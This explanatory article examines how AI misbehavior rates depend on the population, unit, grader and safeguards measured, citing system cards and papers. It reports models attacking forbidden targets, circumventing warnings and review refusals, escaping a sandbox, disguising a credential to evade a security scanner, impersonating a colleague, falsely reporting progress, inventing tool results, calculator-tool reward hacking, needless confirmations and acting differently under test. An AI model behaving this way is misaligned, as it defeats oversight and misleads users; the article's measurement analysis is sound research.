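# Choosing the reference distribution for reported AI misbehavior rates

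## What a misbehavior rate is a rate of

A misbehavior rate is the share of some set of interactions in which an AI model does a specified unwanted thing, such as deleting a user's data without permission or writing content that its developer's policy forbids. Many published rates come from system cards, the documents developers release with a new model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. The same model can have a rate above 50% on one set of interactions and below 0.2% on another. Readers therefore need to know a rate's reference distribution, meaning the population of interactions it covers and how much each kind of interaction counts.

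OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports several misbehavior rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI released in July 2026, as a baseline for its successor. In extremely hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. When Sol met a warning or an access error in simulated professional work, it tried to get around the barrier 64% of the time. Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions ended in an outcome such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak in 18.8% of cases. When Sol generated new responses in 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past work, a monitoring model flagged serious misconduct in 0.135% of them.

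The largest of these numbers is more than 470 times the smallest. Each is a rate over a different population, so they do not conflict. The question "how often does Sol misbehave?" has no answer until someone specifies the population.

Real use also includes several populations. In consumer chat, a person asks questions in an app such as ChatGPT. Through an API (application programming interface), other companies' software sends requests to the model, usually with instructions that the company has written. Enterprise customers give their staff accounts that the organization controls, often with access to internal documents. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, read files, run commands and change programs over many steps, so they can break things that a chat reply cannot. Anyone reporting a rate for "production traffic" therefore has to choose which of these to include. Williams, Sheahan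 and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated rates for ordinary ChatGPT use and excluded Enterprise, API, Codex and employee traffic, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. They note that their production rates best describe the remaining traffic.

### The weighted sum

Let a scenario *x* be one kind of situation in which the model may find itself, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that it misbehaves there. If *w*(*x*) is the weight of that scenario, with all the weights adding up to 1, the rate is

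$$r=\sum_x w(x)\,p(x).$$

Williams and colleagues use notation that separates the model, which determines the probabilities, from the population of conversations, which determines the weights. They write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of misbehavior of category *c* when model *X* answers in conversations drawn from the past traffic of model *Y*.

A test suite has weights too, even if no one writes them down. If the rate is a plain average over the suite's *n* cases, each case has weight 1/*n* and everything outside the suite has weight zero.

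An invented coding agent that meets only three kinds of situation is enough to show how much the weights matter.

| Scenario | Probability of misbehavior | Weight in ordinary use | Weight in a stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 0.05% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Access error blocks the task | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Impossible task, forbidden shortcut in reach | 60% | 0.1% | 50% |

In ordinary use the rate is

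$$0.989 \times 0.0005 + 0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.001 \times 0.60 \approx 0.0021,$$

or about 0.21%. In the stress test it is

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.35,$$

or 35%. The agent is the same in both columns, and its behavior in each situation is the same; the second figure is some 167 times the first purely because of the weights.

The low figure also depends heavily on rare situations. About three-quarters of the misbehavior in ordinary use comes from the two unusual scenarios, which together make up 1.1% of the work. If impossible tasks made up 1% of the work rather than 0.1%, and routine edits correspondingly less, the ordinary rate would rise to about 0.75%. An evaluator who knew every *p*(*x*) exactly could still get the overall rate wrong by a factor of three or four by misjudging how often one rare scenario occurs.

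The measured size of an improvement also depends on the weights. Suppose a retrained version of the agent never takes the forbidden shortcut but otherwise behaves as before. Its stress-test rate falls by 86%, from 35% to 5%, but its rate in ordinary use falls by only 29%, from 0.21% to 0.15%. Applying the stress-test reduction to ordinary use would greatly overstate the improvement.

OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Astra has some of this character. The reductions below follow from its published rates.

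| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted targets in hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Unwanted persistence after a warning | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Bad outcomes in workplace tasks, model alone | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Bad outcomes in workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

In the replayed coding tasks, serious flags fell by 53%. For business customers, OpenAI reported that Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol on a benchmark of the "hardest business scenarios". Astra does better than Sol in every one of these comparisons, which is decent evidence that it misbehaves less across a range of situations. How much less depends on the population measured. The next generation's results were also uneven. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*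 (2026) that the two new models performed much like Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Four things that fix a figure

A misbehavior rate has a definite meaning once the reader knows the population, the system under test, the unit of count and the grader. The population deserves the closest look because evaluators often choose it for being unusual.

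The planted-target test is an example. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark of hacking exercises in which a model wins by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and put a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no authorization to attack. Retrieving the second flag took roughly as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so the model could probably get it even though it would almost certainly fail the assigned task. OpenAI had reason to test this because hard ExploitGym problems were central to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which earlier models had misbehaved severely. But the company also writes that the result describes "behavior under test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal production use", and that Astra's score of zero, which rests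 on two planted services, does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

The test of persistence after warnings has a different population, with much lower stakes. Each run begins just after the model hits a barrier, such as an access-denied error or a content restriction, and counts as a failure if the model looks for another way to do what the barrier forbids. OpenAI notes that most of these situations are low-stakes, so this figure is one of the less alarming of Sol's four even though it is the highest.

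Small differences between scenarios can change the rate a great deal. A similar test was also set in office work and began just after a refusal, but the refusal came from Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex. Sol tried to get past it in 5% of runs, compared with 64% for the warnings, with both tests at maximum reasoning effort (the setting that lets the model think longest before acting). Auto-review's denial message includes an explicit instruction to avoid similar actions, which may explain much of the gap, though the tasks also differ. When OpenAI ran slightly updated versions of its tests later in September, Sol's rate rose to 7.3% on the Auto-review test and to 59.6% on the planted-target test.

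A cleaner comparison holds the type of misbehavior constant. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), about 5.2% of Sol's responses to a set of challenging prompts about sexual content broke the policy (a score of 0.948, where 1 means no disallowed output). OpenAI built that set around cases its existing models handled badly. It forecast a rate of 0.07% for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The first rate is about 74 times the second, and both are for the model's output before any outside filter acts.

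The system under test may be a bare model or a model with some or all of the protections that surround it in a product. One such protection is OpenAI's confirmation policy, written instructions that tell an agent when it must stop and get the user's approval, for instance before making a purchase or sending certain messages. With the policy in place, Sol's workplace rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. In OpenAI's breakdown, unauthorized transactions fell most, from 38.0% to 7.4%, as one would expect from a rule about asking before spending. Data leaks fell from 14.1% to 8.8%, and service disruption went from 0.8% to 1.0%, which is probably no real change.

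Users get this policy by default, so 8.0% is the better guide to Sol as a product, though it still comes from deliberately treacherous tasks. OpenAI supplies the policy in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words, and lets API developers customize it. The 18.8% figure is also useful, because a developer who weakened the policy might get a rate closer to it. The policy also changes how the two models compare, with Sol's rate about 5.5 times Astra's without it and about 2.7 times with it. Astra's rate fell only slightly with the policy, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

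The 55.4% and 64% figures come from Sol at maximum reasoning effort without OpenAI's system-level safeguards. For the warnings, OpenAI thinks many of those safeguards "would plausibly stop the circumventions".

The unit of a misbehavior rate is whatever its denominator counts. When OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 ChatGPT turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy, the unit was one reply. The planted-target figure counts whole runs, each of which can contain many actions, any one of which might be the attack. Because the units differ, the ratio of the two figures has no useful meaning.

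Finally, the rate depends on the grader, the model or person that decides which outputs count as misbehavior. Williams and colleagues define their reported rates as the outputs of fixed measurement procedures "which have been validated but may be imperfect". Grader errors matter most when misbehavior is rare. In later runs of the planted-target test on Astra, the grader flagged one attempted attack, which a manual review found to be a false positive. Without the review, the measured rate would have come entirely from that one mistake.

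The grader's criteria matter as much as its accuracy. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement for Astra that Sol "went beyond the authorized target" 48% of the time. The system card reports 55.4% on what appears to be the same planted-target test, counting "substantial" attacks. Presumably either the counting rule or the set of runs differed, but readers can't tell which from the two numbers.

The tasks, the system and the definition of misbehavior can all change between one reported rate and another. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, on a harder version of the workplace tasks that kept the cases most likely to go wrong. The rate was 0.84%, compared with Astra's 3.0% on the easier version. Dots also had a custom confirmation policy, which their software gave higher priority among the agent's instructions, and OpenAI describes the 0.84% as a rate of severe misalignment,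 apparently a narrower category than the earlier "misaligned outcome". The two percentages alone therefore don't show that dots are safer than Astra in Codex, and OpenAI found similarly low rates when it ran the harder tasks in both.

### Propensity and capability

A misbehavior rate is meant to measure a propensity, which is how often a model does something when the situation leaves it free to do so. This differs from a capability, which is what the model can do when it tries. The distinction affects how to read the rate, though OpenAI blurs it in places by describing its tests of whether models obey restrictions as tests of "baseline capabilities".

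The updated planted-target test separates inclination from ability fairly well, because OpenAI reported both attempts and successes. Sol attempted the forbidden attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0% of all cases, or about nine of every ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, attempted it in 19.7% of cases and succeeded in 9.9%, or about half of its attempts. Sol attempted the attack three times as often as Luna but succeeded more than five times as often, because Luna is also a weaker hacker. A rate that counts only completed harm can therefore make a less capable model look well-behaved, and it can rise between generations even if the models' inclinations don't change.

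Astra's result was zero because it made no attempt to go after the planted flags, though it had the skill to do so. On Sandbox Bench, another of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

A measured propensity can fall for reasons other than better behavior. OpenAI reran the warnings test on Astra with different allowances of simulated time, and unwanted persistence fell from 17.2% with four minutes to 15.0% with a year. OpenAI cautions that the one-year figure may reflect a model that engaged less with the task, since Astra spent less simulated time working under that allowance. More generally, a model responds to everything it can see, including signs that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In the weighted sum, the test and the real situation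 it imitates are then separate scenarios with different values of *p*, so an evaluator who gives the test result the correct real-world weight will still get the wrong rate.

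## Counting by message, task, run or user

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Of the 98 actions in the 22-minute run, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

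If both count as misbehavior, the rate is 2% of actions, 100% of changes to outside systems, 100% of runs, or about 5.5 per hour. The agent had taken about 17 actions before it began waiting, so its rate per action was near 12%. The rate then fell to 2% while the agent waited and did nothing useful. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so a per-action rate can make a struggling agent look better behaved.

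### The units in use

| Unit | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|
| Assistant turn (one reply) | How often is a single reply bad? |
| Conversation | How often does a chat contain at least one bad reply? |
| Action (one command, click or tool call) | How often does a single step do something unwanted? |
| Agent task | How often does a piece of delegated work involve misbehavior? |
| Hour of agent work | How often should a supervisor expect trouble? |
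| User per week | What share of people encounter the misbehavior in a week? |

A task is an assignment and a run is one attempt at it, so an agent that tries a task five times produces five runs. Rates per conversation, run or user usually measure the share with at least one failure, so a chat with ten bad replies counts the same as a chat with one. An hourly rate is the number of failures per hour, so it can exceed 1.

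Security tests sometimes count a set of attempts as one unit. In its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts and credits the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This suits the threat because an attacker needs only one success.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety audit of 2,518 real agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. The audit found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases, so at most 2.6% of runs contained one. Based on the average run lengths, the agents took roughly 78,000 steps, so about one step in 1,200, or 0.08%, was unsafe. The per-run figure is about thirty times the per-step figure for the same behavior.

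### From one action to a whole run

Let *p* be the chance of misbehavior in one action. The chance that an action is clean is 1 − *p*. If every action has the same *p*, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that *n* actions in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance *R* of at least one misbehavior in the run is whatever remains:

$$R = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

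With a chance of 1 in 100,000 per action and a run of 300 actions,

$$R = 1-(0.99999)^{300} \approx 0.003,$$

or 0.3%. Runs of this length are realistic, since Williams and colleagues write that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls.

When *np* is small, *R* is close to *np*, so multiplying 300 by 1 in 100,000 gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut becomes inaccurate for longer runs or higher rates. At the same *p*, the chance of misbehavior is 9.5% in a run of 10,000 actions and 63% in a run of 100,000, where the shortcut would give 100%. The formula $p = 1-(1-R)^{1/n}$ converts a per-run rate back to a per-action rate.

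For time, the equivalent is $R = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where *λ* is the rate per hour and *t* is the number of hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this form for ordinary task failure. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human would need. An agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life.

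Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length can't establish that either. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so those still going after an hour are disproportionately on easy tasks, and the pooled failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

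### Why independence fails

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Real failures cluster, partly because some tasks are much more likely to go wrong than others. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, runs agents repeatedly on the same tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of these sets of runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that independence predicted.

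The same arithmetic applies to misbehavior as to success and failure at the task. If *p* varies between runs, putting its average into the formula overstates the share of runs affected, because misbehavior is concentrated in the runs where *p* is high, and a second instance in the same run doesn't add another affected run.

Errors also cluster within a run. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. These are mistakes in doing the work, and misbehavior may cluster more or less than they do.

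When errors cluster, a given per-step error rate affects fewer runs. A rough calculation from the software-engineering figures, assuming that each step depends only on the one before, gives a long-term error rate of about 4.8% of steps. Over 28 steps, the average length of these runs, independent errors at that rate would affect 75% of runs, while the clustered errors affect 58%.

Some of the clustering may come from difficult tasks producing many errors, without one error causing the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) provides better evidence of causation. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and plan a task required, then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. They estimate from failure notes on three agent benchmarks that 20% to 48% of failures look similar, though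 they had to judge this by hand.

The length of a task can also change *p*. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps and each time found lower accuracy on the same first steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of material that the longer tasks required. A per-step rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones, which would make the formula understate the risk. Clustering has the opposite effect, so the direction of the overall error isn't obvious in advance.

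*CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models as AI companions and found that the average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. If each turn independently carried a 9.8% risk, 51% of seven-turn dialogues would be unsafe. This comparison is rough because averaging over models with different rates creates some of the gap. The longer dialogues also seem to have started with milder messages, since only 16.4% of the unsafe dialogues went wrong at the first turn, while the one-turn rate would suggest at least a third.

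### Same message rate, different users

Clustering matters most when the unit is a person. Suppose two deployments each have 10,000 users, and each user receives 100 replies a week. In the first, every reply has a 0.1% chance of being bad. In the second, the chance is 10% for 1% of users, perhaps because they discuss a subject the model handles poorly, and zero for everyone else.

| | Even risk | Concentrated risk |
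|---|---|---|
| Expected bad replies per week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rate per reply | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Users with at least one bad reply | about 950 | about 100 |
| Share of users affected | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Bad replies per affected user | about 1 | about 10 |

The second deployment looks nearly ten times safer by the user rate, but it may do more damage. Ten replies that encourage the same person's delusion are probably worse than one such reply to each of ten people. Leaks of private data, however, could do more harm when they affect more people. The total number of incidents is also harder to predict when they cluster among a few users, even if the average is right.

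Chatbot use is uneven in this way. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to detect emotional use in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Failures specific to emotional conversations would probably mostly affect that small group.

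OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) published a share of weekly users alongside a share of messages for three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | Users' share ÷ messages' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |

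When both shares use the same definition and period, the last column equals the average number of messages per active user divided by the average number of flagged messages per flagged user. If active users sent an average of 70 messages a week (an invented number), a ratio of 7 would mean that flagged users averaged ten flagged messages each that week.

The published figures don't support much more precision than that. Rounding alone means the ratio for psychosis or mania could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, which makes the ratio smaller. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement matter a lot for events this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce a message share of 0.01% even if there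 were no real cases.

All these percentages describe the state of users, not how often the model failed, and ChatGPT may have answered most of these users well. Based on 800 million weekly users, The Decoder converted the user shares into about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two categories.

Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing what share of those conversations the model handled badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut noncompliant replies in mental health conversations by an estimated 65% in production, but it did not give the rate before or after the update. It also reported that the updated model complied with its guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations, which OpenAI had picked because they were likely to produce bad answers. Multiplying the 8% failure rate on that test by the 0.07%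 of users would not give the missing rate, because the two figures cover different populations and use different units.

### Harm that builds over a run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's existing tests had missed several kinds of unwanted behavior, which appeared when staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to share a result only in the company's chat system, but the benchmark it was working on called for public submissions. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and posted the result publicly. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised a credential to get past it.

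OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. OpenAI then restored limited access. It concluded that a test should reflect "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in a run.

The sandbox case shows why many short tests can't replace a long one. If a model needs an hour of attempts to find a way out, ten-minute tests will record no escapes however many there are, even though six of them are equivalent to one hour-long test under the independence formula. It is unclear how common such cases are, because OpenAI described incidents without giving a rate per action, run or hour. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the problem situations with the new safeguards, the safeguards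 caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity.

The scanner case illustrates a different problem with small units. Splitting up a piece of text is ordinary programming, so a grader shown only that step might well approve it, even though the steps together amount to misbehavior. Similarly, in OpenAI's harder tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals the user's harmful intent, though the whole conversation can. A grader that saw each exchange alone could pass every reply and miss the failure.

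Models may also behave worse as a conversation lengthens. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's safety training can degrade in long exchanges, so the model may point a user to a suicide hotline at first but respond less safely many messages later. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single high-risk messages about suicide and self-harm but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios, which gives failure rates of 1.4% and 14%. This gap doesn't by itself show that Claude gets worse as a conversation continues, because with a constant, independent failure rate of 1.4% per reply, the chance of at least one failure would reach 14% in about eleven replies. The two tests also used different cases and criteria.

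*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in chatbots, mainly scores the reply to a user's first message. It adds a separate test on real conversations of two to five turns, chosen because the first reply had no violation but a later one did. These conversations show that scoring only first replies misses some failures, but they can't show how many because they were selected for having later violations.

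Deployment simulation also grades a single reply, but that reply can come late in a real conversation, so the method captures some effects of conversation length. It can't capture how a new model reacts to its own earlier mistakes, because an older model wrote the preceding replies. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

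## Rates weighted by ordinary use, measured by replaying past traffic

A usage-weighted rate weights each scenario by its share of deployment traffic, so it also predicts how often the misbehavior will occur in future use. If 0.05% of replies in ordinary traffic break a policy, about 50 of the next 100,000 will too, as long as the model and its users stay the same. A stress-test rate can't be used this way, because the test suite's mix of prompts differs from what users send.

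Forecasts are appealing largely because they can be tested. A developer can state the rates it expects before release, run the same graders on real conversations afterward, and compare the two. Outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's report of the result because the conversations are private, though they can do a rougher check with public chat collections.

The other advantage is coverage. A large random sample of real conversations includes situations that nobody would have thought to write a test for. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends largely on replaying enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to detect what went wrong in them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the same study, adds that extending coverage then takes more computing power instead of the labor of writing new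 tests.

For some misbehavior, frequency matters most. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, writes that tricking a model into some hateful statements is of little concern "so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice". That reasoning would not apply to help with a biological weapon, where one success could be a disaster. OpenAI accepts this limit and keeps targeted tests for rare, severe harms. In its experiments, it could not expect replay to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

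### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A model that hasn't launched has no ordinary use to measure, so deployment simulation uses traffic from the previous model. Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described the approach on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. A larger study followed in June 2026, with final numbers in July. It uses slightly refined versions of the post's misalignment categories and sets out five steps for forecasting the behavior of a candidate model *X* from the traffic of a deployed model *Y*.

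1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with *Y*. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard everything after it.
2. Have *X* write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list of categories, fix a grader prompt for each category, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
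5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with *X* and compare.

The graders in step 4 need to stay the same. If they became stricter after release, the model would look worse than forecast even if its behavior matched the forecast exactly.

In symbols, let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be the sampled prefixes and $X(h_i)$ the new model's reply to the *i*-th. Let $g_c$ equal 1 if the grader finds misbehavior of category *c* in the reply and 0 otherwise. The forecast is

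$$\hat r_c(X\to Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_c\big(h_i,X(h_i)\big).$$

Replaying sampled traffic estimates the weighted sum without anyone having to list the scenarios or guess their weights, because common situations turn up more often in the sample. A conversation with 50 user messages has 50 chances of contributing a prefix, while a single question has one, so the result is a rate per reply in which long conversations and heavy users count for more.

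The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model from August 2025. For the misalignment categories, they read both the candidate model's reply and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They needed the chain of thought to identify "fabricated facts", which the category defines as information the model presents as true even though its own reasoning indicates otherwise, so honest factual errors don't count.

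Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4 Thinking. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, extremist material and replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

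### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecast rates with the observed rates, one for each category in each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 5 to 10 the same as one from 100 to 200. They made the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but the other 40 were retrospective.

OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two, 19 were within a factor of four, and the remaining one was off by a factor of 21.

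These eight categories show the range of results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
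| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The rate of false claims about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

A high correlation is only limited evidence of accurate forecasting, though, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others. Any method that predicts high rates of fabricated facts and low rates of extremist content will correlate well with the true rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87. The median error of that assumption is also a factor of about 1.5, and its worst error is a factor of five.

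### The contest with last year's rates

Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The result did not support this hypothesis (*p* = 0.66).

They scored each method by how surprising its forecast made the real data. If a method forecasts a rate *p*, and *K* of *N* sampled replies turn out to contain the misbehavior, its score is

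$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. For each category they subtracted the score of the old rate from the score of the simulation. If neither method were better, each of the 20 differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test runs through all of the roughly one million combinations of signs. About 66% of them favored the simulation at least as much as the real results did.

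The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse overall, because its losses were larger. Its loss on fabricated facts roughly canceled its gain on false claims about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same. The score gives every case equal weight, so a few common misbehaviors determine the result. For extremist content, the simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate of 4.6 than the old rate was (1.3 against 0.9), but this gain changed the total only about a seventieth as much as the loss on fabricated facts.

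Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes the old rate hard to improve on as a prediction. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. It also predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time across the three launches. These are real strengths, but splitting the categories by how much they changed uses hindsight, because the old rate was guaranteed to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category in the first group.

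Before a release, the developer doesn't know which rates will change and has only the old production rate and the forecast. For GPT-5.4, those two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a decrease, but the behavior became more common. For a release decision, this kind of error is more dangerous than a false alarm.

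Comparing replayed rates for two models works better than comparing a replayed rate with a production rate, because any constant distortion in the replay affects both models. Williams and colleagues give replayed rates for the old and new model in nine disallowed-content categories at each of three launches. The replayed rates differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of those 27 cases, and the production rate moved in the same direction in 10 of the 12. A developer who wants to know whether a model is getting worse should therefore replay the old model too.

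### Forecasts made before and after release

OpenAI used an early version of the forecasts in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 5, 2026), which described the replay as a pilot and concluded that the launch was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". By the study's later measurements, false claims about tools and calculator hacking were both about three times as common as under GPT-5.2. Hate and encouragement of emotional dependence more than doubled, and extremist content rose about fivefold.

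All of these rates were still below 0.35% of replies, so whether the increases are "very significant" depends on whether one looks at ratios or absolute numbers. The extremism figure is also uncertain, because at GPT-5.2's rate of about 0.8 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain only one or two cases.

For harassment, the system card's forecast was 46.6 per 100,000, down from 55.9 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 63.4. Not every category can be compared this directly, because the GPT-5.2 baselines in the card and the study sometimes differ. For sexual content, the baseline is 59.5 in the card and 88.7 in the study.

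Williams and colleagues made the forecasts in their final paper without seeing the results, but they did not make all of them before GPT-5.4's release. They first filed forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans, on March 6, 2026, which they say was before the release. (Their measurement dates imply a release on March 5, so one of the dates is probably a day off.) They then made the replay environment more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, keeping the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses and tests. The model had been in use for more than six weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21.

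After looking at the results, the team found two mistakes in its inputs. One concerned a separate baseline built from challenging prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong figure had made the old rate look like a poor forecast, so correcting it made the simulation compare less favorably with the old rate.

| Version | Categories where simulation scored better | Average score difference (negative favors simulation) | *p* |
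|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 | +0.000048 | 0.64 |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20 | −0.000078 | 0.20 |
| Final, with corrected inputs | 11 of 20 | +0.000032 | 0.66 |

The simulation's results were never statistically significant at the usual threshold, even with the error in its favor. To their credit, Williams and colleagues report all three versions and base their conclusions on the least favorable one.

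Another preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit of production conversations found none. The threshold is based on the sample size, since a behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies and would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With up to ten new kinds of misbehavior at that rate, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than 10 times is at most about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every behavior that occurs ten times or more, which is the weaker part of the argument.

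### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a deceptive behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the score was supposed to reward. The GPT-5.4 card lists the same kind of behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests the model may do it to avoid having to cite sources.

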